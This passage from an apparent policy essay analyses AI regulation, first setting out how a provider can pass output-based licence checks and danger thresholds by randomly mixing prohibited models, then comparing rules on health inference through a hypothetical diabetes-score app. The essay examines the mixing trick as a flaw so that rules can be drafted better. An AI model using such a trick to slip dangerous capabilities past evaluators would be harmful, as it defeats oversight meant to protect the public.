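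In the paper's example, a test has three possible results, and the regulator prohibits three distributions: (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). A provider that has all three models and picks one at random for each query produces the first result with probability

(0.35 + 0.35 + 0.30) / 3 = 1/3

The other two results work out the same way, so the mixture is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is not on the prohibited list. Singh and colleagues simulated a regulator that checked a provider's results against each listed distribution separately, and it granted the mixture a licence. A regulator that also prohibited every mixture of the listed distributions did not grant the licence. The distributions are so similar that it takes a few thousand observations to build up the evidence.

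Danger thresholds can have the same flaw. Suppose a rule prohibits any system that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks or at least half of a set of biology tasks. Model A solves 60 percent of the hacking tasks and 10 percent of the biology tasks, and model B does the reverse. The rule prohibits both. A system that sends each query to A or B at random scores 35 percent on each set, so the rule allows it. But a user with a hacking task can ask again, and in five tries has a 97 percent chance of reaching model A at least once.

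Any checklist that a provider fails by missing a single item tends to have this problem. The regulator can prohibit all mixtures of A and B, but this also excludes an honest company whose only model scores 35 percent on both. It can instead cap the average of the two scores at 33 percent, which makes the prohibited set convex and stops A, B and the mixture, but would allow a model that solved 60 percent of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks. A limit on one average score, such as success on hacking tasks alone, passes the test without adjustment.

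The theorem applies to a regulator that sees only outputs and influences providers only through their expected profits. No government runs a licensing scheme like this for AI. An inspector with access to the company's servers would see two models and test each, and a company that fears criminal liability may refuse a gamble that is profitable on average. The result is most useful for checking a proposed rule, since a drafter can ask whether two systems that fail it could pass when combined. If they could, the regulator needs access to the separate models or has to choose between the errors above.

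### One diabetes score under each type of rule

A hypothetical product shows how these rules differ. A company recruits 1,000 volunteers who agree to share their step counts and diagnoses, and trains a small model on the data. Its app shows each customer a monthly "metabolic trend" without mentioning disease. A year later, the company sells the underlying diabetes scores to a life insurer in Colorado, which uses them to set premiums.

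| Type of rule | When it acts | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input rule on hospital records, such as HIPAA | Never | Nothing, because the volunteers supplied their own data | The whole product |
| List of sensitive data, limited to stated diagnoses | When the company collects the volunteers' diagnoses | Volunteers' consent | Customers' steps and scores |
| Rule on medical claims, such as the FDA's | When the company markets the app | Wellness wording and validated clinical-looking values | The sale to the insurer |
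| Inference rule, such as Washington's | When the company scores a resident, and again when it sells the score | Consent unless she asked for the score, and signed authorisation for the sale | Customers elsewhere, and those who agree without understanding |
| Right to reasonable inferences (proposed) | Before scoring at scale, and when a customer objects | A justification for using steps, and proof of reliability | A company that hears an objection and keeps the score |
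| Licence for models that infer illness (proposed) | Before the company uses the model, or even trains it | Tests of safety, accuracy and privacy | Later misuse, unless the licence limits who may buy scores |
| Frontier danger thresholds | Never | Nothing, because the model is tiny and diabetes isn't a listed danger | The whole product |
| Use rule on outcomes, such as Colorado's | When the insurer uses the score | An inventory, oversight and testing for racial discrimination | People with diabetes who pay more because the score is right |

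The rules that apply early require regulators to predict what the company will do later. A regulator who licensed the wellness app in good faith might never have heard of the insurer. Colorado's rule applies when the harm is concrete, but by then the insurer has the score, and it could keep a copy even if it had to stop using the score to set premiums.

If an advertiser bought the scores instead, Colorado's insurance rule would not apply, and Washington's law would protect only people in Washington. A company looking for the lightest rules can therefore choose among uses as well as sources of data.

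### What these rules would cost

Rules on capabilities can require companies to collect more sensitive data, because they can only test whether a model infers an illness on people whose diagnoses they know. If every company with step, sleep or shopping data had to check which illnesses its models could infer, each would need medical facts about hundreds of people per illness, and some would acquire health data for the first time.

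Researchers would bear part of the burden. A university team that wants to know whether walking patterns predict heart failure can't describe a model's accuracy and risks until it has built the model, so it couldn't provide that information when applying for a licence to train. Wachter and Mittelstadt avoid this problem by requiring justification only before deployment at scale. Marks suggests independent ethics boards for companies' profiling research, modelled on the boards that review federally funded studies of people. Review takes time, but university researchers already go through it, while companies that run similar studies often don't.

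The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar objects more broadly that privacy scholarship concentrates on "nebulous privacy harms" and neglects what data technologies achieve, including in health. A rule on uses can answer this objection better than a ban on collection, because it can permit a heart warning and forbid a higher insurance premium based on the same readings. But a badly drawn rule, such as one against inferring illness without consent, could stop an app from telling a user to see a doctor.

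Enforcement is the harder problem, particularly when a company infers something and acts on it privately. Colorado can ask an insurer for its inventory of models because it already licenses insurers and can suspend those that don't cooperate. Advertisers and app makers have no equivalent supervisor in most of the US. Their customers see an advert or a price, with no sign of the inference behind it.

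Outsiders can look for a pattern in the results, but they need many volunteers. Suppose a platform shows a glucose monitor advert to 15 percent of users with diabetes and 10 percent of otherwise similar users without it. Researchers would need about 680 volunteers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would also have to rule out innocent explanations, such as users with diabetes having searched for a monitor themselves. The study would cover only one advert for one illness on one platform.

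A regulator with legal power to demand records could do much better, unless the system never records the inference, as may happen with advertising that optimises for clicks. To find out whether such a system treats people with diabetes differently, the regulator would have to test it on people with known diagnoses, or require the company to do so. Either test would again need the medical data that the company had not needed.
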